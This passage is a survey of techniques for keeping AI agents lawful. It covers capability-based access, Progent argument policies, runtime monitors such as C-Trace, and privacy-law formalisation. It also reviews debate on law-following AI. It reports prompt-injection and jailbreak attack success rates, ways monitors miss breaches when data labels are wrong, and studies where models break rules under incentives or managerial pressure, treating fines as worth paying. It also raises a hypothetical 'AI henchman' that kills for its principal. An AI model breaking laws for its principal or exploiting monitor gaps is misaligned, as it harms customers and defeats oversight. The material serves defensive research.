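The agency's agent carries the new access to the translator, so the protocol has to guard against a dishonest agency. If the agency could use the access on the way, it could send messages that the shop would blame on the translator. The shop therefore seals the access so that only the translator can open it. The agency might also swap in its own fake service and let the shop be blamed for it. To prevent this, the translator's software sends back a sealed request that only the shop can open, and accepts the access only through that request.

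Horton cannot show that the translator is a real person, since the agency may have invented the identity. Miller and colleagues say that the shop can blame the translator instead of the agency once it knows that the two are independent. Each party keeps its own log, and the protocol is designed not to produce records that a party could not later deny. The logs are enough for the shop to decide whose access to cut off, but a court would need better evidence, such as the signed delegation certificates that Zhou (2026) proposes in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*.

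### The right to pay and the wrong payment

About half of the attacks that succeeded against Alhindi's limited agents used the function for sending money, which the agents needed to pay a genuine bill. The capability for that function allowed payments of any amount to any recipient. The main objection to relying on capabilities for legal compliance is that most of a business's legal duties concern how it uses powers it legitimately has, and an agent with the right to pay can still make an unlawful payment.

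Narrower capabilities help, as in the mailing example, but a shop with hundreds of suppliers would need a new one for almost every bill. Advocates therefore add policies that check a call's arguments, meaning details such as the recipient and the amount. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of this kind. A rule for paying one of the shop's bills might look like this:

```
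allow send_money when { recipient == "Alpine Tents" and amount <= 900 }
```

Progent checks every tool call against the current rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and an SMT solver compares the old policy with the new one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

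$$A(P_{\text{new}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{old}})$$

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. A malicious email might cause the model to propose a wider policy, but the proposal alone would not give the agent any new power.

The distinction between narrowing and widening a policy suits the rules on marketing. When a customer unsubscribes, removing her address narrows the policy, so the change can take effect at once. Adding someone who has just signed up widens it, which gives the shop a chance to check that the consent is genuine. A company can also write fixed policies that apply to every task, and no rule that the language model writes can allow a call they forbid.

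On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These rates are not directly comparable with Alhindi's, because the researchers used a different model and a wider range of tasks. They also approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's protection did not contribute to these results. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so such a review need not take much time.

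*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for checking only tool calls, which lets an attacker change what the agent tells its user. It also objects that policy updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver greatly reduces that dependence if someone reviews the expansions carefully, but a model still writes the first policy, which may be too broad if the user's request is vague.

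Progent also checks each tool call separately, so the rule for Alpine Tents would allow ten payments of €900 unless the model tightened the policy after the first one. When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its tools, it cannot check tools built into the agent.

An agent on seL4 could not use such a route, because it would hold no capability for it. Alhindi suggests placing argument policies in a trusted compartment that every call must pass through, but leaves this for future work. The kernel would then ensure that every payment was checked against the policy, but not that Alpine Tents had delivered the tents, because a request containing only a recipient and an amount does not show whether the shop owes the money.

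## The case for monitoring actions and auditing the record

The shop owes Alpine Tents €900 only if somebody ordered the tents, the supplier delivered them, and nobody has paid the bill yet. Many legal duties depend on earlier events in this way. An email that would be lawful on Monday is unlawful on Wednesday if the customer unsubscribes on Tuesday, even though the text, the recipient and the agent's permissions are the same.

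Advocates of monitoring conclude that compliance is a property of the whole trace. They want a program to check the trace against the rules while the agent works and block the breaches it can. Auditors would look for the rest afterwards. This doesn't require knowing how the agent makes its decisions. *Privacy through Accountability* (Datta, 2014) makes this point about hospitals, which can log what doctors and nurses do with patients' records but cannot inspect their thinking. The camping shop is in much the same position with the language model behind its agent.

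Rules about the past need one more operator from temporal logic. The statement $p\ \mathcal{S}\ q$, read "$p$ since $q$", means that $q$ happened at some point and $p$ has held ever since. Leaving aside the exception for existing customers, the email rule becomes

$$\Box\big(\text{Marketing} \rightarrow (\lnot \text{Objects}\ \mathcal{S}\ \text{Consents})\big)$$

The shop may send someone marketing only if that person has consented and has not objected since. This rule correctly allows emails to the woman who unsubscribed in March once she has signed up again in May. The rule refers only to the past, so a monitor can check it just before an email goes out.

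### What a monitor can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program at any attempt to send a message.

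A monitor of this kind has no information about the future, so it has to recognise a breach from the steps taken so far. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event never happens. If an execution $\sigma$ breaks a safety property $P$, there is a step $i$ after which nothing can repair the breach:

$$\sigma \notin P \rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \tau\ \ \sigma_{\leq i}\,\tau \notin P$$

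Here $\sigma_{\leq i}$ is the first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation. "No marketing after an objection" is a safety property, because nothing the shop does later can unsend the email. "The shop eventually answers every complaint" is not a safety property, because the shop could still answer tomorrow, however long a customer has waited. In a similar example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

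A deadline, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach, is a safety property because nothing done later can undo a violation. But a monitor cannot enforce it because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe. One of its example rules forbids any login for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins until the time is up. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after every request. This rule can't be enforced because the breach occurs when the clock ticks, which the monitor can observe but not prevent. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach involves an event it could have blocked.

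### The duty to erase

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their data "without undue delay". If Ana asks the camping shop to delete her account and the shop's agent ignores her, there is no action for a monitor to block.

The monitor also cannot determine exactly when the shop is too late, because Article 17 does not give a number of days. The shop could set its own limit of 20 days and have the monitor alert an employee after 10. This would make a breach less likely, but the employee would still have to act on the alert.

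Basin and colleagues mention later research on more powerful monitors, which can add actions as well as block them. Such a monitor could delete Ana's record itself on day 20. It would need access to every database that held her data, and it would need rules for which data to keep, since tax law may require the shop to store her invoices.

The monitor can much more easily enforce a related ban, such as "after a person asks for erasure, no message may disclose that person's data". This is a safety property, and every breach would be a message that the monitor can block. But the shop could obey the ban without deleting anything.

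### Privacy law as rules about flows of information

Researchers working on privacy law dealt with many of these difficulties long before today's AI agents. They started from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is a right to appropriate flows of personal information. For example, a doctor may properly receive a patient's diagnosis but not pass it to the patient's employer. Each norm in the theory specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition for sharing it, such as consent.

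*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expressed privacy norms in temporal logic, so that a norm could refer to earlier events, such as consent, and to later ones, such as notifying the person. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) applied the approach to two American statutes: HIPAA, which protects health information, and GLBA, which protects the customers of financial institutions. It formalised all 84 clauses of HIPAA's privacy rule that concern disclosure, and 15 clauses of GLBA. With the legal text and explanations, the result fills about 120 pages.

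Some clauses permit a disclosure if a condition holds, while others allow one only if a condition holds. DeYoung and colleagues combine them as follows:

$$\text{MaySend} = \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big) \land \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

To be lawful, a disclosure must fall under at least one permission ($\varphi^{+}$) and meet every restriction ($\varphi^{-}$). For example, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment, but it normally needs the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes. If it sends the notes to another doctor for treatment without that authorisation, the permission applies, but the disclosure is unlawful because it fails the restriction.

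Writing the formulas exposed what the researchers consider a loophole in GLBA. A clause in the statute limits how a company may pass on customer data it received from a bank, but only if the company received the data directly. If a bank gives data to one company, which lawfully passes it to a second, the clause does not restrict what the second company does with it.

DeYoung and colleagues also found that blocking unlawful disclosures in advance is not enough to enforce either statute. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and no program can determine from a list of messages whether the hospital has that suspicion. The hospital could require a person to approve each access to a record, but waiting for approval might delay emergency treatment. The researchers therefore recommend that software assume such conditions are met, allow the access and leave the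 conditions to be checked in a later audit.

By one estimate, with standard message formats and well-designed procedures, 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses would need no auditing of individual disclosures. If trained staff without legal or medical expertise made brief checks, the totals would rise to 47 and 12. The remaining clauses would take more work from experts.

### Auditing an incomplete log

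Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, designed an algorithm for these audits. It treats each statement about the log as true, false or unknown. The Prolog version of the British Nationality Act, by contrast, treated anything it could not show as false. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing only the open questions. If $L$ is the log and $\varphi$ the policy, then for every log $L'$ that adds information to $L$:

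$$L' \models \varphi \iff L' \models \text{reduce}(L, \varphi)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". Checking the residual policy later therefore always gives the same verdict as checking the whole policy again.

In one of the paper's examples, an organisation's records department must answer people's requests for their own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. Alice asks for her medical records on day 3. An audit on day 7 finds her request but no answer, so the residual policy requires an answer by day 33. On day 11 Bob, who works in the records department, sends Alice a message. The next audit confirms Bob's role and the date, but a person must decide whether the message contained Alice's records and whether it was infeasible to answer sooner. An audit of the GDPR's "without undue delay" requirement would raise the second question too.

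The HIPAA formulas contain 881 basic conditions, and 578 of them need human input. Garg and colleagues estimate that simple measures such as standard message formats would let a program decide 402 of the 578. They could not estimate how much work the remaining 176 would cause, because they had no real data on how often each clause comes up. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports an implementation that was fast enough for practical use, though they tested it on simulated logs.

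### Checking Bing's data pipelines

Microsoft put a related approach into daily use at its search engine, Bing. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that checks whether Bing's data-processing programs follow the company's privacy policy. The system examines how data can flow between programs and files rather than a trace of individual actions.

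Lawyers and privacy staff write the rules in a language called Legalease. The promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising looks like this:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

As in Catala, an exception sits inside the general rule it modifies. Each clause also matches a sentence in the policy's English text, so the people responsible for that sentence can maintain both.

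A second program, Grok, works out what kind of data each file contains, which is difficult because Bing's engineers may store IP addresses under thousands of different names. Grok can infer the type of data from database column names, which covers everything but is unreliable, or use labels added by developers, which are reliable but cover little. Grok then tracks the data from file to file. If a program reads full IP addresses and writes shortened ones to a new file, an advertising program is allowed to use the new file but not the original.

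The system covered tens of millions of lines of code written by several thousand developers. Each day it updated the data inventory in 20 minutes and checked the whole policy in ten. A team of five had built it from scratch. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Bing was already using Grok a year before Legalease arrived, but writing policies for it had been cumbersome. With Legalease, Microsoft staff accurately encoded nine clauses of Bing's policy in less than 15 minutes on average, according to Campus Technology's *Put Lawyers To Work Automating Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014).

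Bing's programs did the same thing each time they ran. But an agent may use the same tool lawfully in one conversation and unlawfully in the next, so checking the agent's compliance requires a record of each conversation.

### Four GDPR rules for an agent's trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents a prototype monitor called C-Trace. It sits between the agent's software on one side and the language model and tools on the other, and records six kinds of event: user messages, the agent's replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests.

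C-Trace adds two labels to each event $e$. The first, $C(e)$, is the set of categories of personal data in the event, such as email addresses or dates of birth. A program called the extractor finds these by searching the text. The second, $\Pi(e)$, is the set of purposes the event serves, such as customer support or marketing, and comes mainly from a table that assigns a purpose to each tool.

Four formulas, slightly simplified here, then express four principles of the GDPR. The first is consent:

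$$\forall i\ \forall \pi \in \Pi(e_i)\ \big[(C(e_i) \neq \varnothing \land \pi \notin \text{LegInt}) \rightarrow \exists j < i\ \ e_j = \text{Consent}(\pi)\big]$$

If an event involves personal data, someone must have consented earlier to each purpose $\pi$ it serves. The exceptions are purposes in *LegInt*, for which the organisation relies on a legitimate interest under the GDPR. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday" and asks the agent to sign them up. C-Trace records consent only when it is given through the application's opt-in mechanism, so the claim has no effect and the marketing email does not go out.

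Purpose limitation requires the organisation to have declared every purpose in advance:

$$\forall i\ \ \Pi(e_i) \subseteq \text{Declared}$$

If the shop has declared only support, sales and marketing, its agent cannot export customer data for analytics.

Data minimisation limits tool calls to the data that their purposes require:

$$\forall i\ \big[\text{ToolCall}(e_i) \rightarrow C(e_i) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e_i)} \text{Necessary}(\pi)\big]$$

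An agent arranging a refund may look up an email address and an order number, but not a date of birth.

The last formula covers erasure. After a request concerning person $s$, no later event may disclose who $s$ is:

$$\forall i < j\ \big[e_i = \text{Erasure}(s) \rightarrow \lnot \text{Discloses}(e_j, s)\big]$$

When an event breaks a rule, C-Trace blocks it or, in some cases, removes the unnecessary data and checks the event again. An audit log records every event and its verdict, including blocked events. Checking the formulas typically takes about two millionths of a second per event.

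Kahani and colleagues say the formulas are one reasonable reading of the GDPR and that users can replace them. Two of them need changes. Any earlier consent satisfies the consent formula, even if the person later withdrew it. Using the "since" operator would avoid this. The erasure formula is the kind of ban described above, so an organisation could satisfy it while keeping all the data.

### Tests with attacks

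The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, which worked for an online shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. They adapted the first three from published examples and wrote the fourth themselves. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each rule. A program produced half of them by rewording a few basic requests in various styles, such as role play or legal jargon. The other half opened with prompts from public collections of attacks on language models. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and did not refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the monitor and not the model's own refusals.

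Kahani and colleagues compared C-Trace with two filters that check each event separately. One blocks tool calls containing certain categories of data, and the other uses Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. For the online shop, the attacks that began with public prompts succeeded at these rates:

| Rule under attack | No monitor | Category filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
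| Consent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Purpose limitation | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Erasure | 96% | 90% | 96% | 0% |

The filters can detect a government ID number but have no record of whether a customer has consented or asked for erasure. The category filter also blocked at least 98% of the bank's ordinary requests, because the bank needs identity documents to open an account. C-Trace blocked no ordinary requests for any of the four agents.

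Lack of memory explains only part of the difference, although Kahani and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to it. The formulas for purpose limitation and data minimisation can be checked one event at a time, so a filter with no memory could enforce both requirements if it had the same labels and the same lists of declared purposes and necessary data.

C-Trace's 0% held for every agent and every kind of attack, and it follows from the test's design. An attack on the consent rule counted as successful if, for example, the trace contained a marketing call with no earlier consent to marketing. C-Trace blocks exactly those calls. The test and C-Trace used separate code but the same definition of a breach, so as long as the labels are correct, C-Trace cannot miss a breach that the test would count.

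The researchers therefore checked the definitions separately, by giving GPT-4o mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and asking it to judge 251 of the breaches that agents had committed without a monitor. It agreed that 88% of them were breaches. Agreement was 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation and 91% for purpose limitation, but only 71% for consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the disagreements to real ambiguity about when consent is needed to use a support channel for another purpose. A language model's opinion is weak evidence of what the law requires, but the result suggests that the consent formula is the most open to dispute.

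### When the labels are wrong

The researchers also deleted some of the data labels at random. With 10% of labels missing, up to 12% of breaches got through, depending on the agent and the rule. With 50% missing, the figure rose to 60% for erasure requests at the bank. Adding false labels at a rate of 10% caused C-Trace to block up to 16% of ordinary dialogues.

No attacks on purpose limitation got through, but the researchers deleted only data labels, not purpose labels. They also deleted labels at random, whereas many real errors are systematic. An extractor that cannot recognise Polish addresses will miss them every time, so a shop with many Polish customers could have far more undetected breaches than the extractor's average error rate suggests. Kahani and colleagues conclude that C-Trace's reliability depends more on the labels than on the formulas, and they advise blocking events whose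 labels are uncertain. That would stop more breaches but also more lawful work. The log may also not record everything the agent did.

### Policy as code in commercial products

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the same rules in temporal logic and Rego, so that outsiders could check C-Trace's verdicts with standard tools. The temporal logic version matched C-Trace's verdicts on all 400 traces they tried, and the Rego version matched them on all 720.

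Rego is the language used to write rules for Open Policy Agent, a widely used tool for policy as code. A company keeps its access rules in files apart from its other software, where people can review and test them, and a separate program answers each request with "allow" or "deny". That program normally doesn't store earlier requests, so it could apply the consent and erasure rules only because the researchers gave it the whole trace.

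Amazon's language Cedar works in a similar way. A sketch of the shop's marketing rule might be:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"campaign",
        action == Action::"sendMarketing", resource)
when { resource.hasConsented };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendMarketing", resource)
when { resource.hasObjected };
```

Here the `principal`, Cedar's word for whoever makes the request, is the agent, and the `resource` is the customer. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, much as DeYoung and colleagues combine the clauses of HIPAA. Amazon's engineers have used Lean to prove that a formal model of Cedar always behaves this way.

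In December 2025 Amazon announced a preview of a policy feature for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against Cedar rules before the tool runs. Unlike C-Trace, the feature is part of a commercial product, but the customer's own software must supply the history. If the shop stores consent and objection as two separate facts, the `forbid` rule will block lawful emails to anyone who unsubscribed and later signed up again.

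Cedar also evaluates its rules only when it receives an authorization request. If Ana asks the shop to erase her data and the agent does nothing, Cedar receives no such request, and the delay goes unnoticed unless the shop has a separate program to track deadlines.

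## The case that lawfulness needs judgement

Type systems, capabilities and monitors can all apply a rule, but someone has to write the rule first. Before any program can use Article 13's exception for existing customers, a person must decide whether a sleeping bag is "similar" to a tent. Two groups of critics think that the law is full of such decisions and that formal rules therefore miss a large part of it. Some legal theorists hold that people must always be able to dispute what a rule means, and that self-enforcing code prevents this. Supporters of law-following AI instead want agents to read the law for themselves and refuse to break it.

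### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained open texture with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle or an electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely does not settle the question. Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot avoid this problem. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because they never thought about toy cars, they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's play. According to Hart, judges who have to make that choice when a case arises use discretion, and ask whether the new case is close enough to the clear ones in the ways that matter.

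Legislators could remove doubt about what a ban on vehicles in a park covers by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but the ban would then include electric wheelchairs. Hart objected that legislators who write such definitions decide cases before anyone has thought about them.

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, applies the idea to computers. Code needs terms with one exact meaning, so programmers have to interpret the law before the facts of any case exist, and they can add only the exceptions they foresee. A court can read a phrase such as "good faith" in light of unexpected events, and Hildebrandt regards this flexibility as a strength of written law. Interpretations also change over time. British lawyers describe a statute as "always speaking", meaning that courts may apply its words to new circumstances. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*,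 warns that an outdated translation into code is "never listening".

### Three ways to define "similar"

Suppose the camping shop's programmers have to replace "similar" with something a computer can check. They could count two products as similar if they belong to the same category in the shop's catalogue. Tents and sleeping bags are both under "camping", so the agent may send its offer. But if the shop later merges "camping" and "water sports" into "outdoors", a kayak will count as similar to a tent, and the shop will have widened its own legal permission by reorganising its website.

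They could instead use sales data and count products as similar if customers often buy them together. This seems closer to what a tent buyer might expect to hear about. However, it would exclude a second tent, the most similar product, because hardly anyone buys two. The agent's emails would also affect the data. If they persuaded enough tent buyers to order sunglasses, sunglasses would count as similar to tents. Hildebrandt makes a related point about measurement in general, quoting the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's remark that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

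Or the shop's lawyer could write a list of similar pairs. The list might be accurate at first, but next year the shop may start selling camping insurance, or a court may rule on what "similar" means.

The purpose of the exception is to allow offers within an existing customer relationship, so the shop's lawyer could argue that the test is what a customer would expect, and that people buy tents and sleeping bags for the same trip. The customer's lawyer could reply that consent is the general rule, so courts should read the exception narrowly and limit it to products that do the same job. Both arguments are reasonable. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the research project Hildebrandt leads, describes law as "an argumentative practice", which it contrasts with applying logic or statistics. On this view, better software cannot discover whether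 sleeping bags are similar to tents. A court makes the answer authoritative by giving reasons for one reading.

### Room to contest and disobey

Hildebrandt's deeper objection is about who decides what a rule means. Under the rule of law, a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and an independent court decides what it means if someone objects. Self-enforcing code combines these steps. When a government writes a benefit rule as a program that stops payments automatically, the programmers have already interpreted the rule, and claimants find out how when their payments stop.

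Someone has to read a written rule and then act on it, which leaves time to notice a mistake or object. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism* argues that legal systems depend on this delay, as well as on flexible interpretation and the chance to put things right afterwards. Diver uses "legalism" for treating rules as commands that people just have to follow, and "legality" for a system in which citizens also help make and dispute the rules.

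Being able to disobey a rule also matters, because someone who thinks the rule is invalid, or does not apply to them, can break it and defend themselves in court. If they win, the law becomes clearer for everyone. Code that makes the rule impossible to break also prevents these court cases.

Diver gives the example of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit run largely through a digital system. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the system's interpretation of the law differed from the legislation. The system also gave officials no way to work around the errors, for instance by accepting a claim earlier than usual when fairness required it. Some of the people who most needed the law's protection did not get it. The charity said that more careful design could have avoided some of these problems, and did not think that going digital made them inevitable.

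The objection is much weaker against the camping shop's checker, which controls only the shop's own agent, than against a benefits system, which decides what the state gives a claimant. If the checker lets through an unlawful email, the customer can still go to court, and the judge can ignore the shop's definition of "similar". If it blocks a lawful email, an employee can send the message by hand. Hildebrandt accepts that the output of such systems remains contestable as long as courts can review it. The danger grows if thousands of shops buy the same compliance software, because the supplier's reading of "similar" could then become the rule in practice, with few disputed emails reaching a judge. The objection also applies far more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to make breaches physically impossible than to a shop's email filter.

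Both theorists accept some uses of computers in law. Diver accepts programs that help legislators find contradictions in a draft, because the law they pass is still a text that people can interpret. Hildebrandt proposes "legal protection by design", which builds safeguards such as a right to appeal into automated systems. Hildebrandt argues that people affected by a decision should receive both an explanation of how the system works and a legal justification from whoever uses it, and stresses that the two are different. A proof that the sleeping-bag email was permitted would explain how the program reached its answer, but if the proof took *Similar* as a given fact, it would contain no reason for calling the products similar.

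### Agents that read the law for themselves

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that much earlier scholarship rests on the outdated assumption that computers cannot understand ordinary legal language. Scholars therefore imagined programmers hard-coding a few fixed rules. Today's leading models can read a statute, look up court decisions and reason about both, so an agent could consider the arguments about tents and sleeping bags much as a lawyer would.

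O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders, and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones, at least where the stakes are high. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal within the limits of the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to benefit. In one of their scenarios, agents working for a president hack a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order, and some would refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, motives that an AI henchman lacks.

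The proposal draws on law instead of ethics partly because law is more legitimate. Elected legislatures make the law, whereas AI companies employ a tiny, unrepresentative part of the population. People also largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

AI models have quickly improved on tests of legal ability. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, although models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, and newer models are more capable.

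An agent of this kind handles Hart's problem better than fixed code does, because it can interpret the law when an unexpected case arises. But it still needs a way to choose between interpretations. If it relies entirely on its own reasoning, it may act on an eccentric conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, provided it ignores improper influences. For example, it should not conclude that an act is legal because it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. Prediction is little help with rules that courts rarely get to consider, including many that bind governments.

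Predicting how a court would rule doesn't settle how much legal risk to accept. Suppose the shop's agent estimates a 70% chance that a court would call the two products similar, and it has 10,000 tent buyers to email. If the customers' circumstances are alike, the same legal question decides every email, so either all of them are lawful or none are, rather than 7,000 being lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

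### Duties for agents and for the people behind them

Under the proposal, the law would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", meaning something that can act and has legal duties but need not have rights. A court could then decide that the agent itself had broken the law. Companies are a partial precedent, since the law already imposes duties on them, though they also have rights.

People would have duties too. O'Keefe and colleagues give examples for each stage of an agent's life:

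- A developer must take reasonable care to ensure that the agent follows the law.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that does not, apart from listed exceptions.
- Whoever deploys such an agent is liable even without being careless.
- Anyone who knowingly uses one is liable.

Governments would face the strictest requirements, because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits. An agent would have to pass a test of whether it obeys the law before a government could deploy it. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting people cancel a contract that an AI henchman has induced them to sign, and building chips that run only certified agents.

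The proposal does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It focuses on core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It also leaves open when private companies should have to use law-following agents. A camping shop's marketing emails are therefore not a main concern of the proposal, even though "similar" is a good example of a word that hard-coded rules handle badly.

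### Disagreements in Cambridge

More than 40 scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 and disagreed about whether it is needed. Some thought companies would be careful enough if they had to pay for the harm their agents cause, as employers do for the wrongs of their employees. Others expected insurers to end up paying, and pointed out that insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity. Few disputed that the threat of being sued would restrain a government's agents less than its human officials.

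Participants also worried that AI agents might obey the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may have written some rules assuming nobody would enforce them strictly, and millions of law-abiding agents could make those rules far more burdensome. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, a view close to Hildebrandt and Diver's.

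Another question was whether an agent should be a textualist, who gives most weight to the ordinary meaning of a law's words, or a purposivist, who gives most weight to what the law is for. The choice could decide the sleeping-bag case, because a textualist might say that a sleeping bag is nothing like a tent, while a purposivist might say that a camper would welcome the offer. A developer who trains the agent to favour one approach makes much the same kind of choice as a programmer who defines "similar", but the developer's choice affects every law the agent reads and is harder to see.

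Many laws require people to act reasonably. According to Lawfare, one study found that human jurors and language models judging negligence both give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. This similarity could support letting models make such judgements. But some scholars think agents should meet a higher standard than people. Under one proposal, an AI's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

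Other laws depend on what someone intended. Participants were evenly divided on whether human intentions are real inner states or simply the best explanation of a person's behaviour, but for AI systems most preferred some version of the second view. A court that took this view of the Philadelphia tip would ask whether an intention to mislead the police explains the model's conduct better than an attempt to produce example content.

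Some critics of the "legal actor" idea feared it would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal, for the process to be fair.

Formal methods came up mainly as a way of explaining legal conclusions. An argument graph represents each argument as a point and draws an arrow from one argument to another that it attacks. In the usual version, an argument stands if every argument attacking it is itself defeated. Take three arguments about the email:

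- *A*: sleeping bags are similar to tents because people use them on the same trip.
- *B*: courts should read exceptions to consent narrowly, so *A* fails.
- *C*: a court has rejected the narrow reading, so *B* fails.

If the graph contains only *A* and *B*, *B* defeats *A*. Adding *C*, with its imagined court decision, defeats *B*, so *A* stands. The computer works out which arguments stand, but people or a language model must supply the arguments and decide which attacks are sound. Researchers have used such graphs for American trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and the European right to a fair trial, and others are combining symbolic methods with language models. The proceedings don't settle how far people still need to represent legal rules symbolically now that language models can read them.

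### Whether models obey the law under pressure

An AI agent can understand a law and still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 language models as company purchasing chatbots and compared the results with three theories of why people obey the law: fear of penalties, respect for authority, and the law's power to express what society expects. Each theory explained part of the models' behaviour. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about how others had fared all caused large compliance failures, even when the rule was in the model's instructions.

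Stating the penalty could even reduce compliance. A chatbot told that a purchase would save €20,000 but break a rule carrying a €5,000 fine may decide that the fine is worth paying. An AI henchman would reason the same way, although nobody had designed these models to be henchmen. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply.

Instructions had a stronger effect in *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which tested agents on commercial tasks where they could choose copyrighted material. Telling agents to obey copyright law greatly reduced violations. Telling them to disregard it sharply increased violations by models with downloadable weights, but had less effect on proprietary models. People also did the tasks. They chose copyrighted works about as often as the proprietary models did when copyright wasn't mentioned, but did better than every model when told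 to comply.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) measured task success and compliance separately, by checking the full record of each agent's tool calls against rules drawn from regulations:

| Model | Success rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
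| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.1% | 22.4% |

In each of the three proprietary families, the newer model completed more tasks and complied less. But Llama scored lowest on both measures, so being worse at a task does not make a model more law-abiding. All of these models are now out of date, and the figures do not show how today's models would behave.

An agent can break the law without any pressure from a user. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless, realistic requests and checks whether the details they enter in a tool call comply with EU law. It checks only single calls, so it would miss a breach that depends on several, such as emailing someone after recording their objection.

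These results support O'Keefe and colleagues' view that agents will not follow the law by default. They are weaker evidence about whether developers could train agents to follow it, since none of the studies tested a model built for that purpose. The tests also depend on the methods that law-following AI was supposed to make unnecessary. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* translated regulations into executable rules to score thousands of tool calls automatically, and a mistake in translation could make a lawful agent look unlawful. If a government required agents to reach a minimum score before deployment, someone would have to decide which legal questions had answers clear enough to test.

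### Proofs for the settled part

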